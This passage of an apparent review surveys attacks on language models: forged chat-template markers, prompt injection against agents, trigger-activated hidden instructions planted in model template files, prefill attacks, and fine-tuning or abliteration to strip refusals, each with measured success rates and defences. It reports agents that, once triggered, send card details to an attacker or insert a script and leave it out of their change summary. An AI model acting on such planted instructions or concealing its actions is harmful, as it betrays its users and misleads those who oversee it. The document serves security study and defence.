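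Only the longer retraining stopped both attacks, but Jiang and colleagues consider the resulting loss of performance significant. By their comparison, Vicuna fell from roughly the level of the largest Llama 2 chat model to below that of the smallest. However, the two defences that didn't retrain the model reduced performance about as much and gave less protection. The bigger uncertainty is whether the protection from retraining extends to new attacks, since the team trained and tested the model on the same kinds of altered format. A program that searches for new alterations, like the one Shen and colleagues built, would be a harder test. Jiang and colleagues propose training models on many different templates from the start, but have not tried it.

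### Imitating the template's markers

Most hosted services put the user's text into a template, so the user can't remove any of the template. But the user can still type template markers in the text. If the host's tokenizer converts a typed marker into the real special token, the user's message can seem to end early, and the text after the marker can look like a message from someone else.

Zhu and colleagues used this to make part of a user's message look like a reply in which the assistant had already agreed to help. The model then tends to continue in the same way. Earlier forgeries mostly failed on hosted services because the host's own markers broke them up, so Zhu and colleagues added a way to make the model ignore those markers. On the four models they ran themselves, the attack succeeded on 62.0% of requests. When they replaced the special tokens with random ordinary ones, the success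 rate fell to 28.6%, about the same as asking directly, so the attack's advantage came from the special tokens.

The attack also worked on real services. It succeeded 59.8% of the time on average across five chatbots hosted by Poe and HuggingChat and two commercial APIs, compared with 22.3% for direct requests. The highest rate was 94.1%, for Llama 3.1 405B on Poe. Breaking up sensitive wording with special tokens also reduced the share of attack prompts flagged by Llama Guard 3 from 80% to 19%, because the guardrail was worse than the larger target model at interpreting the altered text.

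Some of the successes counted in these rates are fairly harmless. The test set covers 44 topics, and a success could be an advertisement with a false claim or a draft lease for a house in New Jersey. An automated judge labeled the results as successes or failures. The team checked 50 of these labels by hand for their own attack and disagreed with 4 of the 25 successes and 5 of the 25 failures.

Attackers who used no markers did nearly as well on the same four models. Rewriting requests to be more persuasive succeeded 56.8% of the time, and prompts from an automated search called GPTFuzzer succeeded 61.6% of the time. Adding forged markers raised those rates to about 81% and 82%. The fairest measure of what the markers contribute is probably this gain of 20 to 24 percentage points for an attacker who already knows other ways to jailbreak a model.

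The two commercial APIs served GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, whose templates are private. Zhu and colleagues didn't need the templates, because customers of such an API choose the role label on each message they submit. The researchers labelled an invented reply as the assistant's, and the API formatted it like any other assistant message. The attack succeeded 55.5% of the time on GPT-4.1 and 59.1% on Claude Opus 4, compared with under 24% for direct requests to either. A provider that relies on customers to send the conversation history can't simply refuse past assistant messages from them.

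In these attacks the user misuses the model, but a user can also be the victim. In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in the web pages, emails or files that an agent reads on the user's behalf. An agent trained to give text from tools the lowest priority should give these instructions little weight. Chang, Jun and Lee (2025), in *ChatInject*, put forged markers around such instructions so that they appeared to come from the system or the user.

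The tests covered six open-weight models, each attacked using its own template. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle banking, travel and Slack messages, planted instructions succeeded 5.2% of the time as plain text and 32.1% with forged markers. On InjecAgent, which tests for direct harm and data theft, the rate rose from 15.1% to 45.9%. Forging an entire conversation, in which a user and an assistant gradually agree on the harmful action, raised the InjecAgent rate to 52.3%. The agents also became worse at their assigned tasks. Qwen-3 completed 28% of its AgentDojo tasks when the attack used forged markers, compared with 51% when it was plain text.

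Attackers can also forge reasoning markers. Chang and colleagues added a short piece of fake reasoning that agreed with the planted instruction, and the attack success rate against Qwen-3 on AgentDojo rose from 54.8% to 66.1%. This made almost no difference for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, where the rate went from 51.4% to 48.6%.

The effect of forged markers varied between models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed none of the planted orders without forged markers but 57% of those with them. Grok-2, whose template barely marks who is speaking, followed 16.5% without forged markers and 17.7% with them. Chang and colleagues think that clear markers make a forgery more convincing. That would be a problem for developers, because models need clear markers to tell legitimate speakers apart.

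### When the attacker does not know the template

Attacks written in another model's chat template often failed on open-weight models. On InjecAgent, GLM-4.5 followed almost no planted instructions in any template but its own, and on the other models most borrowed templates worked worse than plain text. The main exceptions were templates similar to the target model's own. Kimi-K2 followed 54% of the instructions written in Qwen-3's template, which closely resembles its own.

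Chang and colleagues then tried seven public templates on the closed models GPT-4o, Grok-3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. This table's averages for a random template and for the best template are calculated from their results.

| | InjecAgent | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|
| Closed models, plain text | 4.4% | 7.6% |
| Closed models, one of seven public templates at random | 15.7% | 15.8% |
| Closed models, best of the seven for each model | 36.7% | 29.1% |
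| Open-weight models, their own template | 45.9% | 32.1% |

Guessing a template at random would have worked much less well than finding the best match, but better than using plain text. The best match succeeded almost as often as attacks on open-weight models whose templates the attacker knew. The rows describe different models, so the gap between the last two rows may also reflect differences other than template secrecy. Gemini on AgentDojo was one exception to the pattern. Five of the seven templates made the attack less successful than plain text, and the best raised its success rate only from 8.2% to 10.3%.

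The guessed templates that worked well often came from another model by the same company. On AgentDojo, Grok-2's template raised the attack success rate on Grok-3 from 8.2% to 37.0%, and gpt-oss's template raised it on GPT-4o from 6.4% to 40.1%. An attacker who doesn't know which model an agent uses can put several templates in the same planted text. On all three open-weight models Chang and colleagues tested, this succeeded more often than plain text and gave more consistent results than picking one template at random.

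Shen and colleagues also attacked commercial models using templates from open models in the same families. They altered these templates and put them into ordinary prompts to five models, including GPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the best template for each model, the attack succeeded on an average of 63% of 100 AdvBench requests, ranging from 40% on Alibaba's Qwen-Plus to 100% on DeepSeek-Reasoner. The researchers didn't report how the models responded to direct requests or to prompts without template text, so it's hard to tell how much the templates contributed.

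The closed models in all these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and the rates for current ones may be quite different.

### Rewriting the template in a model file

People who repackage open-weight models can change the template without changing the weights. Fogel and colleagues tested what a malicious repackager could do with this by adding fewer than ten lines to each model's template. These lines check the user's latest message for an ordinary phrase, such as a request for a precise answer. If the phrase is there, the template adds a hidden instruction to the system message. Otherwise, the model receives exactly the string that the original template would have produced.

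The tests covered 18 models from seven families, including Llama, Qwen, Gemma and gpt-oss, with 500 factual questions for each condition. The altered template contained a hidden instruction to give plausible but wrong answers when a trigger phrase appeared. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when it did. Using the phrase with a clean template, or the altered template without the phrase, changed accuracy by less than two percentage points on average. A user who tested the model before relying on it would probably have noticed nothing.

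The wrong answers were plausible. When asked what Nikola Tesla's father wanted him to become, a model correctly answered a priest with the clean template, but a doctor with the altered one. Llama 3.1 70B, one of the largest models tested, got almost every question wrong when triggered, while the smallest Qwen-3 model, with 4 billion parameters, still got 68% right. Fogel and colleagues think that models that follow instructions better are easier to turn against their users, because the hidden instruction arrives in the same position as a legitimate one. They acknowledge that they have only shown a correlation.

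Another altered template contained an instruction for models to include an attacker's web address in their answers. Models did so only when the trigger was present. With the trigger, they included the address 90% of the time when instructed to make it visible, 81% when instructed to hide it in the page's code, and 67% when instructed to encode it.

The hidden instruction could do more when the model ran as an agent. In one demonstration, the wording of a checkout page triggered the instruction in a shopping agent. In all four trials, the agent sent the (fake) card details to the researchers' server and then completed the purchase normally. In three trials that never reached a checkout, it sent nothing. When a developer asked a coding agent to prepare an application for release, the agent added the attacker's script to the web page and didn't mention it in its summary of the changes.

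On AgentDojo, the altered template got gpt-oss-20b to carry out the attacker's task 69% of the time and Mistral's 8-billion-parameter model 61%, but Qwen3-8B only 19%. Qwen often ran out of tokens while reasoning, or reasoned only about the user's request. Whenever the attack succeeded, Qwen's reasoning explicitly mentioned the hidden instruction and gave it priority, so anyone reading the trace could have caught the attack even if the final answer looked normal.

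Defences against prompt injection did little to stop the attack, because they check what users and tools send, and the template adds its instruction elsewhere. On a second benchmark, a defence that warned the agent to ignore injected instructions cut the attack's success rate on Mistral's model from 83% to 36%, but it also cut the agent's success at its legitimate tasks to zero.

Fogel and colleagues uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face and later removed them. Hugging Face's scanners look for malware and for files that run unsafe code when opened, and they passed the altered files, which contained neither. In 2024, developers of one popular program for running models had fixed a flaw that let a template run arbitrary code on the user's computer. That fix doesn't stop this attack, because the altered template uses only the loops and conditions found in legitimate templates, and the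 harm comes from the English sentence it adds.

The researchers reported their findings to Hugging Face in June 2025. The company replied that the issue was a property of how it displays templates, not a vulnerability in its system, and that it would make no immediate changes. LM Studio, which makes a program for running downloaded models, said that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download. Most users would find this hard because they don't know that a template is a program.

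### Why typed text can act as an instruction

Web developers faced a version of this problem, called SQL injection, long before language models. Suppose a site asks for a visitor's name and pastes the answer into a database command written in SQL. A visitor who types the punctuation that ends the command, followed by a new command, may get the database to run the new one. The standard defense is to send the command and the data separately, so that the database never treats a name as a command.

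A chat template works like the careless website, because it pastes the user's words between markers to produce a single string. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy made this comparison in a comment reported in Willison (2024), *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*. He criticised tokenizers for converting markers that a user types into real special tokens, which at worst creates vulnerabilities "equivalent to SQL injection attacks". Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection for years, thinks the problem extends beyond tokenizers, because models are "incapable of considering the source of the tokens" by the time they process them (Willison, 2025).

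The tokenizer and the model have separate faults. The tokenizer gives a typed marker the same token ID as a real one, which programmers can fix. The model has only learned from examples how much weight to give each part of a string, so even if the tokenizer never makes a mistake, the model may still mistake some text for an instruction because it resembles one.

The tokenizer's fault can also crash the service. *Token Injection* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) was presented at the Black Hat Europe security conference. According to the summary on Thinkst, an index of security talks, a single prompt made up entirely of special tokens could crash the software that many hosts use to run models, such as vLLM and SGLang. The security company Rapid7 describes a related flaw in how vLLM handles images (*CVE-2026-44222*). Without logging in, a user could type the special tokens that stand for an image,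 attach no image, and make the program look for missing data and stop. The flaw was in the program and not in anything the model had learned, so the developers could fix it with an ordinary software update, version 0.20.0.

### How well separation works

The closest equivalent of the SQL fix is to encode the user's text separately, so that a typed marker becomes ordinary word fragments and never a special token. A cruder method, usually called sanitisation, deletes typed markers before the text reaches the model. Encoding works better for honest users, who may have good reasons to mention a marker, such as asking for help with a template.

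Deleting the markers works well against the simplest forgeries. On the four models that Zhu and colleagues tested, it cut their attack's success rate from 62.0% to 26.4%, no higher than the rate for asking directly. Poe and HuggingChat weren't deleting the markers when the researchers checked.

The researchers then found a way around this defense. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, and some ordinary tokens have lists close to those of the special tokens. Replacing the special tokens with the closest ordinary ones restored nearly all of the attack's success. A deletion filter misses these stand-ins because they aren't special tokens, and encoding the text separately would leave them unchanged. The match has to be close, though. On Microsoft's Phi-4, using a slightly worse match reduced the success rate by 34 percentage points.

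Finding good stand-ins requires the model's weights, so this works only with open-weight models. An attacker can search for stand-ins on a downloaded copy and use them against a host running the same model. Here the published weights help the attacker get past the filter, because the template alone doesn't show which ordinary tokens resemble the markers.

Damaged markers can work too. Chang and colleagues changed about a tenth of the characters in their forged templates so that a simple filter wouldn't recognise them, and the attacks still did better than plain text on all three models tested. Some short markers may have survived intact, so this doesn't prove that models respond to text that only resembles a marker.

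Willison describes stronger evidence from research on what the researchers call role confusion. They rewrote attack text to keep its meaning but make its style less typical of a particular role, and the average attack success rate fell from 61% to 10%. If models identify who is speaking partly by style, an attacker who writes in the right style may not need markers, and removing markers won't stop the attack.

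Developers can also train models to respect roles, which helps against orders planted as plain text. The larger gpt-oss model has had this training, and in Chang and colleagues' AgentDojo tests it obeyed only 0.3% of plain planted orders but 51.4% of those with forged markers. The training teaches the model which roles take priority, but the model still relies on the markers to identify who is speaking. Developers therefore need to encode user text correctly so that attackers can't forge the markers, and they still need the training so that the model doesn't obey any text that sounds authoritative.

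Telling the model to be careful is a poor defence against forged markers. On Qwen-3 and Grok-3, Chang and colleagues tried warning the agent, marking off outside text and repeating the user's request. Attacks with forged markers still succeeded more often than plain-text attacks did with no defence. Two detectors blocked more of the forged-marker attacks, but each discarded a tool's entire output whenever it found something suspicious, so the agents failed at much of their legitimate work.

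The template itself can provide some protection. Fogel and colleagues wrote versions that strip role markers from users' messages and label what remains as untrusted. Combined with a safety-focused system message, these templates raised the refusal rate for known jailbreak prompts by 12.5% on average, and the models refused none of the harmless questions. The result is encouraging, but the test was small, covering one model from each family and 100 jailbreak prompts.

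### Whether secrecy would help

A provider can keep a chat template secret only if the model is closed, and even then the benefit is modest. A customer can forge an assistant turn through the API without learning the template. An attacker who wants to forge the template's markers can start with the templates of open models from the same company and keep whichever works best. Chang and colleagues point out that a high success rate suggests the borrowed template resembles the hidden one, so repeated attempts gradually reveal what the hidden template looks like.

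A user with an account can make hundreds of attempts and watch the results, but someone who plants text on a web page may get only one chance against an agent they have never seen. Keeping the template secret probably helps most against the second attacker. Guessing a template at random worked about 16% of the time on closed models, and combining several templates in one text partly makes up for not knowing the right one.

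Zhu and colleagues accept that secrecy can make special-token attacks harder, but regard it as poor security practice. Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets that are easy to replace, and a provider could change how its special tokens are spelled without retraining the model, because the model receives only their ID numbers. But a provider that encodes users' text properly doesn't need to hide the spelling, because a marker typed by a user can't become a special token. Neither secrecy nor proper encoding would stop attacks that rely on style or on the API's own role labels.

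Even a perfectly secret template would not stop attacks that use no markers, which worked almost as well as forged markers in Zhu and colleagues' tests. A provider loses little by keeping its template private, since customers don't need the template, but it should not rely on that secrecy when deciding what else to protect.

Publishing an open-weight model's chat template lets users check downloaded copies for tampering, which they couldn't do if the original were secret. Templates are plain text, so anyone can compare the one in a downloaded file with the developer's original before running the file. The comparison also flags harmless changes that companies make for their own purposes, so someone still has to read the differences.

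## What happens when the user writes the start of the model's answer

Prefilling, or writing the first words of a model's answer, constrains the model more than submitting an invented earlier reply. After an invented reply, the model still generates its next message from the beginning and can open with a refusal, whereas with prefilling the user has already written the opening. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can prefill an answer by adding tokens to the prompt string before the model starts generating.

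### Why a forced opening works

Let x be the request and y₁, …, yₜ₋₁ the tokens of the answer so far. The model normally draws the next token from

P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

With prefilling, the user supplies the first k tokens, written ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ. The first token the model chooses is number k + 1, which it draws from

P(yₖ₊₁ | x, ŷ₁, …, ŷₖ).

When the user starts the model's answer with an agreement to help, the model continues from that agreement, though the request and the weights haven't changed. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) explain in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks* that a refusal is then unlikely to follow.

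Suppose a model answers a harmful request with either "No" or "Yes", and chooses "No" 99% of the time. After "Yes" it writes ten sentences of instructions, with a 1% chance before each sentence of switching to a refusal. The chance that an ordinary request gets the full instructions is

0.01 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.009,

or just under 1%. If the user writes the "Yes", the factor of 0.01 disappears and the chance rises to 0.99¹⁰, about 90%. The developer could train the model to choose "No" 99.9% of the time, which would make ordinary requests ten times safer, but the forced opening would still work 90% of the time.

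Real models behave somewhat like this one. In *Safety alignment should be made more than just a few tokens deep* (2025), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues compared chat models with the base models underneath them. On harmful requests, the two differed mostly in the probabilities of the first few tokens, a pattern the researchers call shallow alignment. When they started a base model's answer with a few words of refusal, it usually went on refusing, although nobody had trained it to. The examples used in refusal training generally refuse from the first word, so a model gets little training in stopping partway through a harmful answer.

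### Testing 23 kinds of opening on 50 models

In February 2026, Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine of FAR.AI, a non-profit research institute, published the largest study of prefilling to date, covering 50 open-weight models from six providers. The 179 test requests were all unambiguously harmful and focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

The researchers tried 23 strategies for writing the opening, most of them new and none designed for a particular model. Some openings were simple agreements to help, while others imitated a system message or cited invented research. Another open-weight model, edited so that it no longer refused requests, wrote most of the openings. It produced five versions for each strategy and request, so every request got 115 attempts.

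Two automated judges assessed the answers without seeing the forced openings. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard scored how much each answer would help someone do harm, from 0 to 5, and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful or harmless. The main results count an answer as a success only if gpt-oss-safeguard scored it at least 4 and Qwen3Guard labelled it harmful. A manual check found a few false positives and false negatives. The researchers didn't verify that the instructions would work, and most of the requests called for general information rather than specialised technical problem-solving.

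They report two success rates. Let S(r, a) be 1 if any of the five versions of strategy a succeeds on request r, and 0 otherwise. Then

best-strategy rate = the highest value, over all strategies a, of the average of S(r, a) over requests;

any-strategy rate = the average, over all requests r, of the highest value of S(r, a) over strategies.

Suppose an attacker has three strategies for ten requests. Strategy A works on requests 1 to 6, B on requests 5 to 9, and C only on request 10. The best-strategy rate is 60%, from A alone, but the any-strategy rate is 100%, because every request has a strategy that works on it. The best-strategy rate describes an attacker who finds one method and sticks to it, while the any-strategy rate describes one who tries everything and can pick out the useful answer. Picking it out may be hard for a novice asking about chemistry they don't understand.

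Repeated attempts alone also raise the success rate. A model that helps with 1% of direct attempts has about a 69% chance (1 − 0.99¹¹⁵) of helping at least once in 115 independent tries. So the researchers also sent every request 115 times with no forced opening, and divided those attempts into 23 groups of five to match the strategies. The table gives results for some of the larger models.

| Model | Direct requests, best group of five | Direct requests, any of 115 | Forced opening, best strategy | Forced opening, any strategy |
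|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 update) | 53.6% | 83.2% | 96.1% | 99.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B Instruct | 23.5% | 67.0% | 91.1% | 97.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.1% | 81.0% | 88.3% | 96.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 15.6% | 16.2% | 73.7% | 96.1% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 7.8% | 8.9% | 91.6% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Next Instruct | 5.6% | 7.3% | 87.2% | 97.2% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking | 0.6% | 0.6% | 32.4% | 75.4% |
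| gpt-oss-120b, opening placed in the reasoning | 0.6% | 0.6% | 17.3% | 25.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b, reasoning skipped | 14.5% | 29.6% | 90.5% | 100% |

For some older models, forced openings mattered less than the last column suggests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave at least one harmful answer to 93.3% of the direct requests, so prefilling could add only five percentage points to its any-strategy rate. The effect is much clearer for Kimi K2 Thinking, which refused over 90% of the requests in all 115 direct attempts but helped with every one of those requests when the researchers wrote the opening.

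Larger models were generally no safer. Size made a clear difference in only one family, Qwen3-2507 Thinking, where the any-strategy rate rose from 69.8% for the 4-billion-parameter model to 84.4% for the 235-billion-parameter model.

Success depended on the wording of the opening. Across six large models, a generic offer to help succeeded on 19.6% of requests on average, an offer that named the subject of the request on 47.1%, and the best strategy, an imitation system message, on 73.7%. After a vague "yes", the model can still continue with "but I can't help with this". Strategies that scrambled the text of the opening did badly.

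### What a reasoning stage changes

A reasoning model writes its trace before its answer, so it can assess the request first. If it concludes in the trace that the request is disallowed, it will probably refuse. Even when an attacker writes the start of the trace, the model can still reach a different conclusion as it continues.

gpt-oss-120b resisted fairly well when Struppek and colleagues put their openings in its reasoning. It usually explained briefly why the request was disallowed and then refused. Even with all their strategies combined, they got harmful help with only 25.1% of requests. But when they left the reasoning empty and forced the start of the answer instead, they got help with every request. Emptying the reasoning alone raised the rate for direct requests from 0.6% to 29.6% over 115 tries. Much of this model's ability to refuse evidently depends on its reasoning.

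Other models show that a reasoning stage isn't protective in itself. DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful help with 83.2% of direct requests when it reasoned and 14.0% when made to skip the reasoning. For the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the figures were 40.2% and 7.8%. One likely reason is that the reasoning trace can contain the harmful material. In successful prefill attacks on the DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models, the reasoning typically contained nearly all of the dangerous content, and the final answer was often a refusal. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the traces tended to contain well-organised instructions or runnable code. An attacker with the weights can read the trace, whereas a customer of a service that hides it would see only the refusal.

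Qwen3-Next Thinking is the only model in the table besides gpt-oss-120b that appears resistant, but its score depends heavily on how the two judges' results are combined. Its best-strategy rate is 87.7% under one judge and 97.2% under the other, and it falls to 32.4% only when both must flag the same answer. The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is firmer because its best-strategy rate is just 19.6% under the judge that scored helpfulness.

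Skipping the reasoning makes the model less capable. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, gpt-oss-120b normally gets 96.2% right. Leaving the reasoning empty and forcing an opening on the answer lowered its accuracy by 10 to 54 percentage points for almost all of the strategies. This loss matters little to an attacker who wants facts the model has memorised, but it would matter to one who needs the model to solve a hard technical problem.

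The researchers avoided most of that loss by tailoring the opening to the model. They looked at how gpt-oss-120b assesses borderline requests, then started its reasoning with an imitation of such an assessment, including the conclusion that the request was safe. This succeeded on 92.2% of the harmful requests and lowered the mathematics score by only 4.8 points. The answers averaged 2,912 tokens, compared with 1,754 for the general strategies. For Qwen3-Next Thinking, a tailored opening raised the success rate from 32.4% to 54.8%, and also ending the reasoning early raised it to 83.8%. The researchers say they did this without extensive prompt engineering.

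Reasoning helps most against an attacker who can't write in the reasoning trace. The safety assessment is ordinary text in the same string as everything else, so an attacker who can write the trace can also write the assessment's conclusion.

### Newer models refuse more, until someone writes the opening

FAR.AI has since tested two newer Chinese open-weight models. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, May 2026) describes tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro through DeepSeek's API. The model refused every direct request about weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. When forced to begin with text that imitated a completed safety assessment, it helped with 99.6% of them. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

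However, a jailbreak posted on social media for an earlier DeepSeek model was easier to use than prefilling. It took about 15 minutes of an attacker's time, compared with about 150 for prefilling, needed only an ordinary user message, and worked on every request. If DeepSeek had blocked prefilling on its API, it would have hindered attackers very little.

The second test was of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as the company's most capable open-weight model in the three-trillion-parameter class. *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* (Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine, 9 November 2026) reports that the model complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. When the researchers wrote the start of its answer, it gave harmful help for as many as 99.4% of them.

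They used the same short opening every time. In the February study, an attacker needed a second model to write openings for each request and might then have to sort through 115 answers. A reusable opening makes both steps unnecessary, and whoever finds one can share it with people who have no skill.

The two companies' older models complied with direct requests more often. In the February study, DeepSeek-R1 helped with 53.6% of requests within five tries and Kimi K2 Thinking with 7.8%. The comparison is rough because the studies used different requests and numbers of attempts. Still, the pattern fits the "Yes" and "No" example if developers had mostly improved the first word of the answer. Direct requests are a poor test of an open-weight model because it can refuse nearly all of them and still comply when the user writes the first sentence of its answer.

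### Which services allow it, and what customers lost

Developers also had good reasons to write the start of an answer. Anthropic's earlier documentation page *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control* recommended it for skipping introductory remarks, enforcing formats such as JSON, and keeping Claude in character during role-play. Anthropic added that a few prefilled sentences could "vastly improve" Claude's performance in some cases where it wasn't doing as expected.

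Anthropic removed prefilling with Claude 4.6. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, a prefill request to Claude Fable 5.1 returns an error, as it did with Fable 5, and developers should put instructions in the system prompt instead. The change broke existing programs. In *Fixing the Claude 4.6 prefilling removal with one import change*, the developer ProAndMax complained of "No deprecation period, just gone" and published a tool that turns each prefill into an instruction to begin the answer that way. The model can disregard such an instruction, so it gives both developers and attackers less control over the output than a prefill did.

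Developers who used prefilling to get JSON have a good substitute. Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) introduced a feature that guarantees a reply in the format the developer specifies, and the feature became generally available in February 2026. Developers have to rely on instructions to make the model skip preambles and stay in character.

DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud still let users write the start of the model's answer. In July 2026, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Gemini models that Panfilov and colleagues tested also allowed this. Their list of models that allowed it included none of OpenAI's GPT models.

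A provider can remove the attack for all users of a closed model by withdrawing prefilling, but a host of an open-weight model can remove it only for its own customers, who can switch to another host or run the weights themselves. Providers that keep prefilling for its legitimate uses have to rely on guardrails or on a model that can recover from a harmful opening.

### Training a model to recover

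Qi and colleagues tried to make refusals deeper by adding training examples that start with the first words of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In the earlier example, this would raise the 1% chance of switching to a refusal before each sentence. If that chance rose to 20%, the model would write all ten sentences after a forced "Yes" only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), down from 90%.

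After a small Llama 2 chat model was trained on the extra examples, prefilling succeeded on under 5% of harmful requests, down from roughly half. The trained model also resisted some other attacks better, including automatically generated jailbreak text, although that still worked fairly often. These are good results, but Llama 2 dates from 2023 and has no reasoning stage. Nobody has yet shown that recovery training holds up against the openings in the February study, which were more varied and included some tailored to the model under attack.

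Another defence requires no retraining. Zhiyu Xue and colleagues (2024) added example answers to the prompt that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals. This made several models more resistant to prefilling, but it also made them refuse more harmless requests. The defence can help a host that controls the prompt, but someone running the model on their own computer could delete the examples.

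Recovery training is at least part of the weights, but it has to work early in the answer. The DeepSeek and Kimi models that refused at the end of a harmful trace recovered too late, because the attacker already had the instructions. An attacker who controls generation can also cut off a refusal when it begins, write another opening at that point and let the model continue. Struppek and colleagues suggest studying this repeated prefilling but have not tested it. In the "Yes" and "No" example, even a model with a 20% chance of stopping before each sentence would need only two or three such restarts, on average, to finish its ten sentences. Someone who has the weights can also edit them to remove the tendency to refuse altogether, including any that recovery training added.

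## What holding the weights adds, and whether safeguards survive it

Prefilling leaves a model unchanged, so an attacker has to repeat it with every request. Someone who holds the weights can change the model once, and it will comply with later requests without special wording. They can train the refusals away or edit out the internal activity that leads to them. They can also use the weights to search for inputs that make the model comply, and some of those inputs have worked on closed models too.

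### Training the refusals away

Training changes a model in small steps. At each step, the training software calculates the probability the model assigns to a batch of text, then adjusts the weights slightly to raise it. Developers teach refusal this way, using examples in which the assistant declines. Hostile fine-tuning uses the same software on examples in which the assistant helps.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that safety training has struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless documents can also undo safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own paperwork may weaken the model's refusals without meaning to.

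The attacker needs some experience with training software, a set of examples and a rented graphics processor. Casper and colleagues estimate that even an attack lasting thousands of training steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Attacking larger models costs more. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, puts the cost of removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3, one of the strongest Chinese open-weight models, at about $1,200.

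Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that simple techniques got past its safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, and that the same attacks failed on Claude models with their safeguards running. Anthropic competes with GLM's developer, so it had an interest in this result. But an attacker who can't reach Claude's weights or switch off its guardrails has fewer options.

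Attackers can fine-tune some closed models as well as open-weight ones, because some providers let customers train closed models through an API. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) tested such attacks on models including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker includes a jailbreak in the harmful training examples and uses the same jailbreak in later requests. OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock service screened for harmful training, while Google's Vertex AI did not. A provider can add such screening or stop offering fine-tuning at any time.

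### Abliteration

Abliteration removes refusals without further training. At each layer, a language model represents the text it has read so far as a long list of numbers. In 2024, Arditi and colleagues compared these lists for harmful and harmless requests in 13 chat models. They called the difference between the two groups' averages the refusal direction. Adding this direction to a model's internal activity made the model refuse, and removing the direction suppressed refusals.

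If h is the list of numbers at some point in the model and r is the refusal direction, scaled to length 1, then removing the direction gives

h′ = h − (h · r) r.

Suppose the list had only two numbers, averaging (5, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The difference is (4, 0), so the refusal direction lies entirely along the first number. The formula sets that number to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The model can then no longer use the first number to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but it keeps whatever the second represents, such as the subject of the question. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and editing a few of the model's weight matrices makes the change permanent.

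*Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) says the edit needs a few hundred contrasting prompts and one GPU. Automated tools now choose the settings, so an attacker doesn't have to understand the math.

Many people don't have to run a tool either, because they can download a model that has already been modified. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the site held more than 6,500 models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or "heretic", after one of the tools. In October, Hugging Face took down a copy of GLM-5.3 that its maker had advertised for offensive hacking, but left up other abliterated copies of the same model. People who don't want to run a model themselves can pay for a hosted one. Abliteration, a company named after the technique, cut the entry price of its service that same month, according to *Abliteration Launches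 Cheaper Version of Its ‘Unrestricted AI‘* (Wright, 2026).

The developer of a more recent editing method thinks newer models have become harder to abliterate, and says the original approach often fails on the latest ones. The more recent method adjusts the weights until the model's internal response to harmful requests resembles its response to harmless ones, rather than looking for a refusal direction. Young tested both approaches on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release from the same developer, and counted how many of 972 harmful requests each edited model still refused.

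| Newer release | Refusals before editing | After removing one direction | After the most effective edit tested | Most effective edit on the older release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 74.3% | 14.0% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 89.3% | 90.1% | 0.6% | 26.6% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 84.1% | 68.3% | 10.8% | 3.6% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 73.6% | 28.5% | 4.0% | 3.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 88.5% | 54.6% | 18.0% | 4.7% |

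Most of these newer models still refused often after the simplest edit, which had no effect on Gemma. But an attacker can try several methods and keep the best, and at least one worked well on every model. The newer method removed nearly all of Gemma's refusals.

The small differences in the table mean little. Young ran each edit only once on the four larger pairs. On the smallest pair, where every edit had a second run, the refusal rate typically differed by about 9 percentage points between runs, and once by 25. Young also limited each search to 100 attempts and capped how far an edit could shift the model's output. People who publish abliterated models don't have these limits, and some of their models refused fewer requests. One public copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the requests, and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%.

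Not all non-refusals are harmful. A separate classifier labeled about three quarters of those from the four larger pairs as harmful, and many of the rest may have been vague or evasive.

### What an edited model can still do

In Young's study, abliteration left models' capabilities mostly intact, which makes it more worrying. Across five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction-following and programming, edited models' average scores changed by between -4.2 and +0.9 percentage points. Clumsy edits can do much more damage. A more aggressive version of one method cut Gemma-4-31B's score on a programming test by 53 points.

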